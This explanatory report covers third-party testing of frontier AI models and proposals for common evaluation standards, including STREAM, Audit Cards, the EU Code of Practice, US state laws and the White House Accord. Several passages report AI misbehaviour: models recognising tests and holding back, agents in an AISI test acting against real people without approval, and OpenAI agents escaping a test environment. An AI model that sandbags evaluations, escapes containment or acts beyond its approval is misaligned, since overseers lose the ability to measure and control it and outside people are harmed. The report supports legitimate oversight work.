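Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio had even less time with GPT-6 Astra, just four working days. With so little time, testers leave things out. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 did not systematically examine how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaks, so SecureBio couldn't say whether a determined user would get past them. Testers might examine a competitor's model much more thoroughly if it had been public for months, and the extra effort could make that model look more dangerous.

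Models may also respond differently to being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they act when they think nobody is watching or controlling them. If one model recognises a test and holds back while another doesn't, the test will understate only the first model's ability.

Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026, AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without its approval. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing environment. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to ask how a tester will contain their unfiltered models, though they could also use that concern as an excuse to refuse access.

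### Money, ties and publication

Testers need the companies' cooperation, so offending a company is risky. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. A tester that insists on four weeks may lose the work and the publicity to a less demanding organisation.

METR says it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. It takes no other payment from them and controls its own research methods. It also discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some company employees.

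Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, argues that such connections are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will have met during their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. That is a good reason to accept some ties, but they should still be disclosed. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its work from inside the company, neither firm addressed a possible conflict of interest in its press release. Accenture has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

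None of this proves that a tester has changed a result. Government institutes avoid some of the financial pressure because taxpayers fund them, but they too rely largely on companies voluntarily giving them access to closed models. Readers can trust a tester more if it has published findings that embarrassed a company and still kept its access.

A comparison can still go wrong at the last step, publication. NPR found no standards for what testers' reports must include or leave out. If a tester examines four companies' models and each company can block its own result, the tester may be able to publish only three scores, and the missing one could well be the most worrying. The ranking would then mislead readers even though every published score was accurate. It is reasonable for an agreement to let a company remove security secrets, but not unwelcome scores.

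Some testers publish full reports on their own websites, which are better evidence than a developer's summary in a system card. Several have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that suggests at least 20 working days for an evaluation and asks testers to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. A reader who knows that a score came from four days of testing can give it less weight, though they can't correct it for the short testing time.

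### How much does outside testing achieve?

Experts disagree about what these tests can establish. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers still can't properly evaluate even the simplest forms of AI. She thinks the results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, agrees that it is hard to learn much beyond the setting of a test. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs a group of evaluators, considers test results among the best safety evidence the industry has.

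These views are easier to reconcile if we separate predicting real attacks from comparing models. We can't use AISI's simulated networks to predict how often an attack on a real company would succeed, but we can use them to show that one model is better than another at the same demanding task, as the Astra results do. Such a comparison requires matching conditions and enough runs, and it holds only for the skill that the task measures.

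Access alone achieves little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised to let evaluators inside. An evaluator working inside Anthropic may see far more than SecureBio does in four days, but that won't help anyone compare Anthropic with OpenAI unless the evaluators at both companies ask the same questions and publish the answers.

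Testing can also produce useful findings that nobody acts on. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside reports on advanced models, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record for 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. Policymakers took up 40 of a larger set of 211 findings, and only one of those 40 led to binding action.

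Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings behind the 86% figure, because the researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific fix and linked it to the finding. A company that quietly retrained its model would count as not having responded. For example, SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant would help with evading screening, and OpenAI then made a fix. Under the study's definition, a fix like this would count only if OpenAI itself described it and credited the finding.

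If an outside test finds a serious weakness in one company's model, a later comparison needs to show whether the weakness is still there, because readers can't give the company credit for a repair they don't know about. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs, like those regulators have for food, medicines and transport. SecureBio needed OpenAI to give it a second model to test before it could confirm that the updated variant refused the screening requests.

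## Writing a common evaluation standard

An outside tester can test models under the same conditions only if it has access to them. Developers still run most dangerous-capability tests themselves, so several groups have proposed standards that would make developers' results easier to compare. A standard could cover what developers report, how they run their tests, which tests they use, or where they set their thresholds, and each of these would help with a different part of a comparison.

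| What becomes common | What readers could then do | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | See how the conditions behind two scores differ, and which score the differences favour | Which model is more capable, if the tests or conditions don't match |
| Test conditions | Compare scores on any test that both developers happen to run | Whether the developers run any of the same tests |
| Tests | Find scores for the same tasks in every system card | Whether the conditions matched, and how much danger a score represents |
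| Thresholds | Read two verdicts as answers to the same question | Whether each developer's evidence supports its verdict |

Common reporting is the easiest of these to adopt because no developer has to change a test. It would let a reader look up whether Anthropic and OpenAI used the same version of ExploitGym and the same token limit. If they didn't, the scores would still not be comparable.

Common test conditions would need rules for attempts, token budgets, refusals and cheating. Common tests would help show whether two models received opposite verdicts because the models differ or because their developers' rules do. SecureBio's virology scores did this for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

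A common threshold would do little without the rest of the standard. In the invented example, developers A and B had the same threshold, but B's model still passed because B tested it badly. A common threshold could make B's verdict more misleading, because readers would assume the two developers' verdicts meant the same thing.

### What STREAM requires

Most of the detailed proposals concern reporting. The most thorough one for dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025). Its authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. STREAM began as a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, wrote for judging reports on weapons tests. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from government,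 civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result. Five people also graded two system cards with a near-final version, and the team clarified the wording in response.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The right-hand column below shows how a developer might fill in an entry for an imaginary test.

| Group | What the developer reports | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would suggest the capability is present or absent, and an example question | Tests whether the model can help a science graduate fix failed steps in making a known virus. A score below 30%, the graduates' average, would be strong evidence that it can't. The developer chose this mark before testing. One typical question follows, with sensitive parts removed. |
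| Test construction and scoring (9) | The number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the marking guide, and how people or a model applied it | 150 open-ended questions, all used. Two microbiologists wrote the marking guide and two others checked it. Three more marked each answer without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They usually agreed. |
| Elicitation (3) | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits | Helpful-only version of the released model, with no filters. Web search, 50,000 tokens per answer, one attempt per question. |
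| Model performance (3) | The scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | 52% on average over five runs (95% range: 44% to 60%). With all safeguards on, 6%. |
| Baseline (5) | How well people did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison | Fifteen microbiologists with PhDs averaged 45% (95% range: 37% to 53%). Each had eight hours for 30 randomly chosen questions, with internet access but no AI. |
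| Interpretation (5) | The verdict, what would have changed it, expected progress, the time for review, and disagreements | The developer treats the model as able to help novices. A score below 30% and no effect in its uplift study would have changed this. It did not register that rule in advance. Better tools may add five points within six months. Staff had ten days to review the results, and one of six disagreed with the verdict. |

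This entry shows that the model scored higher than the experts on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the model may be no better than the experts. The safeguards block most of the model's help. If a competitor reported 60% on its own test, a reader could compare the two sets of conditions line by line but still couldn't tell which model was more capable.

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only when people mark the answers, three only when a model marks them, three only when there is a human baseline, and two only when there isn't. An open-ended test with a human baseline therefore has to meet 23, while a multiple-choice test without one has to meet 19. This is why the 2025 audit, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the three companies it covered out of different totals.

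Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point. In the sample entry, "they usually agreed" would earn half a point, because full credit requires a statistic for how often the markers agreed. Extra detail can't make up for a missing minimum, so a developer that gives the number of runs but no measure of uncertainty gets nothing for that criterion. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise its tests only if it fully satisfies the standard.

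A report earns points for disclosure, so an unflattering answer can get full credit. The invented developer admits that it did not register its rule in advance. That still earns full credit, because STREAM's wording only requires the report to state whether it did.

STREAM's most demanding criterion is probably the one on what evidence would have changed the verdict. To show what they want, McCaslin and colleagues invent a developer that sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. It will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of them hold:

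- The model beats the experts' average on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- It greatly increases the threat in at least four internal scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks it needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1 contain no rule like this, so neither would get full marks. A written rule can still be flawed, though. Under the invented rule, a model that raised novices' success by 80 points but met none of the other conditions would keep its lower rating. Publishing the rule would let outsiders point out this flaw before the developer used it.

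Developers can keep sensitive details out of a public report without losing credit if they confirm in the report that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. This protects dangerous information, but readers then depend on how carefully the independent party checked it. Two developers' reports could both carry a statement even if one institute spent a day checking the first developer's elicitation and another spent a month checking the second's.

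Everything else has to be in one document. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the system card leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. This is a little harsh on developers that link to good sources, but it saves readers from piecing the evidence together.

STREAM's biggest limit is its scope. Version 1 covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, offers only preliminary advice on uplift studies, and isn't sufficient for red-teaming. A card could therefore meet every STREAM criterion while only briefly describing the kind of expert red-teaming that mattered most in Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1. STREAM expects that extending the standard to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward.

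### Three kinds of card

Several other reporting proposals are called cards, after the model cards of 2019. They differ from STREAM in what they cover, and two of them have confusingly similar names.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card records who the evaluators were, how the developer chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and what they examined and how. It also records the assumptions and limits of their methods and who reviewed their work. STREAM has little on how evaluators are chosen or paid, which matters a good deal when an outside tester gets four days with a model.

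The researchers graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine such points, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Scores were lowest for how the developer chose and paid evaluators (0.15) and for access and resources (0.35). Averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so readers can't assume that a company reports consistently. All 20 reports describe models that are now out of date.

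An audit card also lists the changes that would make its findings obsolete, such as extensive further training. A reader could then tell that results for the first version of Claude Mythos Preview might not hold for the second. Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to other guides for the technical details of a test, so an audit card works best alongside something like STREAM.

EvalCards are short summaries of how a developer tested a general-purpose model. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) bases the format on a review of 68 papers about reporting problems. A card lists each benchmark with its score, scoring method and type of prompt, and has separate sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The sample card for a small Qwen model contains eleven capability results and nothing under safety. A reader can spot that gap immediately, but might miss it in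 a long system card. However, the sample cards have no place for human scores, error ranges or danger thresholds, so readers can't use them to see why a developer reached its verdict.

Dhar and colleagues also propose that developers publish a procedure for challenging their claims, with a form, a team responsible for handling challenges, and response deadlines. This would help with the lack of public responses that the Belfer Center found.

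Developers have seldom adopted forms that they have to fill in by hand, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that gathers results already on record into a database. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The software matches different names for the same model and records which part of a benchmark each score comes from and how the tester calculated it. A database built this way could separate scores on the text-only and image versions of the Virology Capabilities Test.

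The data show that people can rarely check a score. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The collection covers benchmarks of every kind, so these figures don't measure how well developers report dangerous-capability tests specifically.

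Software like this can make thousands of published results searchable, but it can't recover a token limit that a developer never disclosed. It would be much more useful if developers reported what STREAM requires.

### Who has adopted what

Evidence of adoption is limited. Staff at leading AI companies commented on STREAM before publication, but that doesn't commit their employers to using it. STREAM was still at version 1 when the 2025 audit applied it. OpenAI's cards now explain the danger mark for each biology test, as STREAM recommends, though OpenAI may have made that change for other reasons. Several outside testers have adopted AEF-1, the voluntary standard on working conditions.

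McCaslin and colleagues cite reproducibility checklists as a reporting standard that spread in machine learning. The NeurIPS conference introduced one in 2019, and they are now common at the field's conferences, which require researchers to describe their data, code and experiments. Researchers have a reason to comply because they want to publish at those conferences. Developers lack this incentive because they can publish their system cards themselves.

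### Common conditions and thresholds

Governments have begun to work on how evaluators should run their tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which nine countries and the European Union belong, gives guidance to outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its members have also published separate advice. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what an evaluation is for and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. According to AISI, France's institute recommends deciding first whether a result would be relevant to a decision. That is sensible advice for a tester with little time, but two testers who follow it may well choose different tests.

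Thresholds are harder to agree on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks of member companies, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every framework covered at least two of three dangers: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways. The companies therefore agreed fairly well on which dangers to cover, though not on where to set the thresholds.

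The Forum distinguishes an enabling capability threshold from an acceptable deployment threshold. A model crosses the first when it could, without extra safeguards, make extreme harm possible. The developer uses the second to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If every company published both judgments under these names, readers would not have to compare Meta's rating of Muse Spark with safeguards to OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.5 without them.

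Even with shared names, developers could disagree about how much harm counts. The Forum found no standard numerical definition of severe harm, though the frameworks broadly concern severe harm to many people or damage of tens of billions of dollars. The UK government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people. An industry standard could adopt that number, but Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions. A single number would require some companies to change what they test for.

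The Forum also leaves open whether to compare models with the tools available in a fixed past year or with those available now. It suggests that companies could promise to be at least as strict as the rest of the industry currently is, and share enough about their safeguards to make that possible. This would stop any one company from being less strict than the others, but they could still all become less strict together.

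### Objections to a common standard

Shared tests may leak into training data, or developers may train their models for the test. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that companies had tried out several versions of a model to do well on certain general benchmarks. On a dangerous-capability test, however, training a model on the answers would make it look more dangerous. A dishonest developer would gain more by training the model to fail those particular questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact, much as Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars.

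A trusted tester could make either problem less likely by keeping the questions secret and regularly replacing some of them. Leaving the rest unchanged would keep old and new scores comparable. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, and outsiders might never notice a leak like the "single_true" setting in OpenAI's protein-binding test. This objection doesn't apply to common reporting, which doesn't require shared questions.

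A fixed standard may also age quickly. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned a general standard for testing AI. Its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* proposes an overarching framework without detailed rules on methods, because AI and the ways of testing it are changing so fast. Such a standard would last longer, but two developers could both follow it and still produce scores that aren't comparable.

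Reporting rules should stay useful for longer than tests. Readers need the number of runs for GPT-6 Astra just as they did for o3, even though some of the tests that challenged o3 are now too easy for Astra. But STREAM is already becoming dated, because none of its 28 criteria specifically covers how the developer scored cheating or whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Both matter much more in 2026 than they did when STREAM was written. The framework behind Reuel and colleagues' cards includes gaming and test awareness. Numbered versions are a reasonable solution, provided that each report names the version it follows and someone keeps the standard up to date.

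A minimum standard may also lead companies that now exceed it to cut back. For reporting, the gain probably outweighs this risk, because some developers publish no dangerous-capability results and even a low minimum would improve on that. STREAM distinguishes meeting the minimum from earning full credit, which gives careful developers a higher standard to aim for.

The worry is more serious for test conditions. If a standard set 20 attempts per task, a developer that used to allow 50 would have a reason to stop at 20, since extra attempts can only raise its model's danger score. A standard could avoid this by requiring both a score at 20 attempts, for comparison, and the highest score the developer can get from the model, for the safety verdict. But the standard couldn't guarantee that developers would put real effort into getting that highest score.

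Detailed reports could help attackers. According to AISI, the Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", which means being open about methods while withholding sensitive datasets and jailbreaks. By this standard, most of the information needed to compare evaluations is safe to publish. An attacker learns nothing useful from a confidence interval or the number of people who marked the answers. Elicitation details are harder to share safely, because the prompts that bring out a model's best performance might also help someone misuse it. AISI has listed what to share and how flexible report templates should be as unresolved questions.

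Different products also need different tests, because a small model on a phone, publicly released model weights and a team of 64 cooperating agents create different risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI, because some of the testing such AI needs is less relevant to other kinds of AI.

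That is a good argument for extra tests, but it doesn't rule out a common core. STREAM already varies some requirements by model. A developer usually has to predict how a model's abilities might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the model is open-weight, because the developer can't take the weights back. The developer of a weaker model can also compare it with a stronger one instead of paying for a human baseline. Developers could run the core tests on the underlying model and add others for each product.

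### Whether auditing is premature

Once a standard exists, auditors can check whether companies follow it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside auditing would be valuable but worries that the current enthusiasm for it is "putting the cart before the horse". Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI. She argues that companies' safety claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor who confirmed such claims would add little.

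Cotra eventually wants shared technical standards with uniform enforcement, but first she wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to exchange details in private, so they learn about each other's methods mostly from public documents. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry help set standards and let everyone judge whether an outside evaluator had done a good job. She accepts that complete openness isn't possible, and METR itself did not publish its prompts or code for the Hugging Face report.

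Supporters of auditing reply that publication isn't enough, because some details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines auditing as checking developers' safety and security claims and assessing their systems and practices "against relevant standards". A proposed scale of four AI Assurance Levels runs from audits of limited length to continuous checks meant to withstand deception. The scale grades how much readers can rely on an audit, but it wouldn't make two companies' tests the same.

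Many matters have no standards yet, which is part of Cotra's point. *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, lists standards for access, audit governance and conflicts of interest among possible projects for trainees, which suggests the work is at an early stage.

Cotra's objection has less force against the tests in biology and cybersecurity, where companies make some precise claims. An auditor with access to the records could check today whether OpenAI ran a test with the settings it reported, whether it left out any runs, and whether it chose its danger threshold before seeing the score. But before anyone could audit Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 remained low, someone would have to define "low" and say what evidence would prove the claim wrong.

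## Who could set and enforce a common standard

A standard such as STREAM helps readers only if developers follow it, and so far following it is voluntary. Lawmakers in the EU and three US states require developers to report on their testing, three leading companies have discussed a shared standards body, and six companies have signed an accord with the White House. Most of these efforts would make developers publish more. Someone would also have to get developers to use the same tests under the same conditions before their results could be compared.

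| Route | Status in December 2026 | What it requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluations and a full report to the EU's AI Office | Choice of tests and thresholds |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework, and summaries of the assessments made under it | Tests, conditions and thresholds |
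| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Tests, conditions and thresholds |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in 2026 | Similar summaries, plus a yearly independent audit | Tests, conditions and thresholds |
| Industry standards body | Proposed | Testing by one organisation before release | Possibly very little |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | What the controls contain |
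| Government institutes | Operating | Nothing; they test models and publish guidance | Whether to give access to closed models |

Only two of these routes, the standards body and the government institutes, would have one organisation run the same tests on several companies' models. The standards body is still a proposal, and testing by the institutes depends on the companies' cooperation.

### The European Code of Practice

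Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Under Measure 3.2 of its safety chapter, evaluations should be at least state of the art. They should also have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to an appendix.

A test has internal validity if its result is sound within the test itself. The "single_true" setting weakened the internal validity of OpenAI's protein-binding test by giving away part of the answer. A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. The laboratory trial with novices showed how hard this is to achieve. A result is reproducible if someone else can repeat the test and get much the same answer, which is possible only if the developer recorded the settings.

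Two developers could meet all three requirements and still produce scores that can't be compared, for example if OpenAI ran ExploitGym and Google DeepMind ran its "key skills" set, both without error. The Code does more about elicitation, because it asks developers to match the effort of a realistic attacker. Developer B in the earlier invented example, which brought out only half of its model's ability, would probably fall short of this. But an official would have to notice the shortfall, and B's report might look normal.

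The EU's AI Office is better placed than the public to notice differences between developers' evaluations. Signatories to the EU's code of practice send the Office a full report on each model but publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. Officials could therefore compare two developers' token limits and refusal rules when outside readers can't. If the Office then told developers which conditions it considered adequate, it could gradually create a common standard without formally writing one. It does not have to rank developers, though, and readers would benefit only if it published its conclusions.

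The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). This was a statement of intent, and a first case would provide much better evidence of how strictly the Commission interprets "state of the art".

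Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. They must still obey the Act but may show compliance in another way, which makes their reports harder to compare with those of signatories. The Act lets developers rely on the Code only until a formal European standard replaces it, so more exact requirements could follow.

### What the American state laws have achieved

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a July 2025 draft, the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The final law kept this approach.

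Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust parts of the law by regulation, which was one way to update it as AI changed.

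New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but sets up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which could build expertise over time. Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had abandoned. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. If auditors check each company against its own framework, they may catch broken promises and missing results, but two companies could both pass with different tests and thresholds.

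Most of the public complaints under SB 53 have come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, the group claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). In July, the group argued that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency report.

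The SpaceXAI complaint concerns the easiest kind of violation to detect, because anyone can check whether a report exists. Even if the complaint succeeds, the resulting report could be of limited use, because the company might comply by publishing scores on benchmarks of its choice with no danger level attached, as it did for Grok 4.1.

A September complaint against OpenAI shows the limits of the law more clearly. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how it meets regulatory requirements. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage, the framework commits OpenAI to giving every new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project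 found no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It also objected that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI used for those models, does not assess loss of control separately.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and that the newer document shows how its practices fit the regulations. A court may have to decide who is right. But OpenAI could comply fully with SB 53 without making its results easier to compare with other developers'. If it had published every missing level and Astra had received a three for cyberattacks, that score would be no easier to compare with Anthropic's results than "Critical" is, because OpenAI wrote the scale and no competitor uses it.

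The penalties are small for companies of this size. A violation can cost up to $1 million, so if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. A developer that wanted to hide an alarming result might be willing to pay that much.

California has taken stronger action over the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena of OpenAI and mentioned wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims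 include public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the state's unfair-competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also opens with agents that acted outside human control. If the plaintiffs win, companies might have to contain their tests better and could become more careful about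 their public promises, but the rulings probably wouldn't give readers a common measure of what the models can do.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. SpaceXAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires companies to summarise their training data, arguing that it violates the right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine disclosure laws far beyond AB 2013. A duty to submit a model for testing might be easier to defend because it regulates what a company does more than what it says, though a court could disagree. President Trump also signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

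### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious arrangement, a US-led body that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

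This is the only proposal that would clearly pass the comparability test, provided the body published its scores. One organisation would run the tests, so developer B's weak testing would no longer decide whether its model set off an alarm. But if the body announced only which models had passed, readers would know that two models had met the same minimum, but not which was more dangerous.

Most firms that trade securities for the public have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A purely voluntary body for AI companies would have neither compulsory membership nor government oversight. A company that disliked its results could leave, and no one outside the industry could reject a rule that suited the members.

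Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held several working-group meetings about a standards body between July and mid-September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would welcome consistent federal requirements but that the leading companies must create a body even without government support. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

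There has been less visible progress since then. In Dublin in mid-October, Hassabis was still arguing for the body, and pointed out that researchers don't agree on what the risks are or how big they are. On 4 December, at a Buckingham Palace reception, he said that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Neither newspaper mentions a founding date, budget or set of tests for the body. The companies at the reception backed principles on AI and human dignity, which aren't meant to shape future regulation.

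Two other September proposals would give outsiders more access without necessarily having them use the same tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that the main American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. That would repeat the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic on a larger scale, with the same weakness unless all the companies first agreed on one set of tests.

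### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that sets out four layers of oversight. Each company sets up internal controls on its models, assigns a team to check those controls, appoints an external auditor, and has an independent board committee review the audit reports.

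According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the auditor's job is to judge whether the company's controls and detection systems work. The controls are supposed to track how models behave in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Most of this concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. An auditor could find that Anthropic and Meta both reliably detect disobedient agents, but still not learn which company's model is better at designing a virus.

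The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the administration and the companies instead agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They are to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then too.

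Those minimum standards matter most for comparing the companies. If all six adopt the same ones, auditors will at least be checking them against a shared text, which nobody can do under SB 53. If each company writes its own, the Accord's audits will each use a different standard. The White House's statement, as CNA quotes it, allows either and doesn't mention publishing the audits.

### Government institutes and Chinese standards

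The British and American institutes have already built tests that have been used on several companies' models, so they have much of the expertise a standards body would need. They influence standards mainly by example and advice. If AISI publishes the token budget and number of attempts it used for a simulated attack, a developer can copy those settings in its own tests. Neither the institutes nor their international network can make a company follow their guidance. In the United States, a June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for examining models before release.

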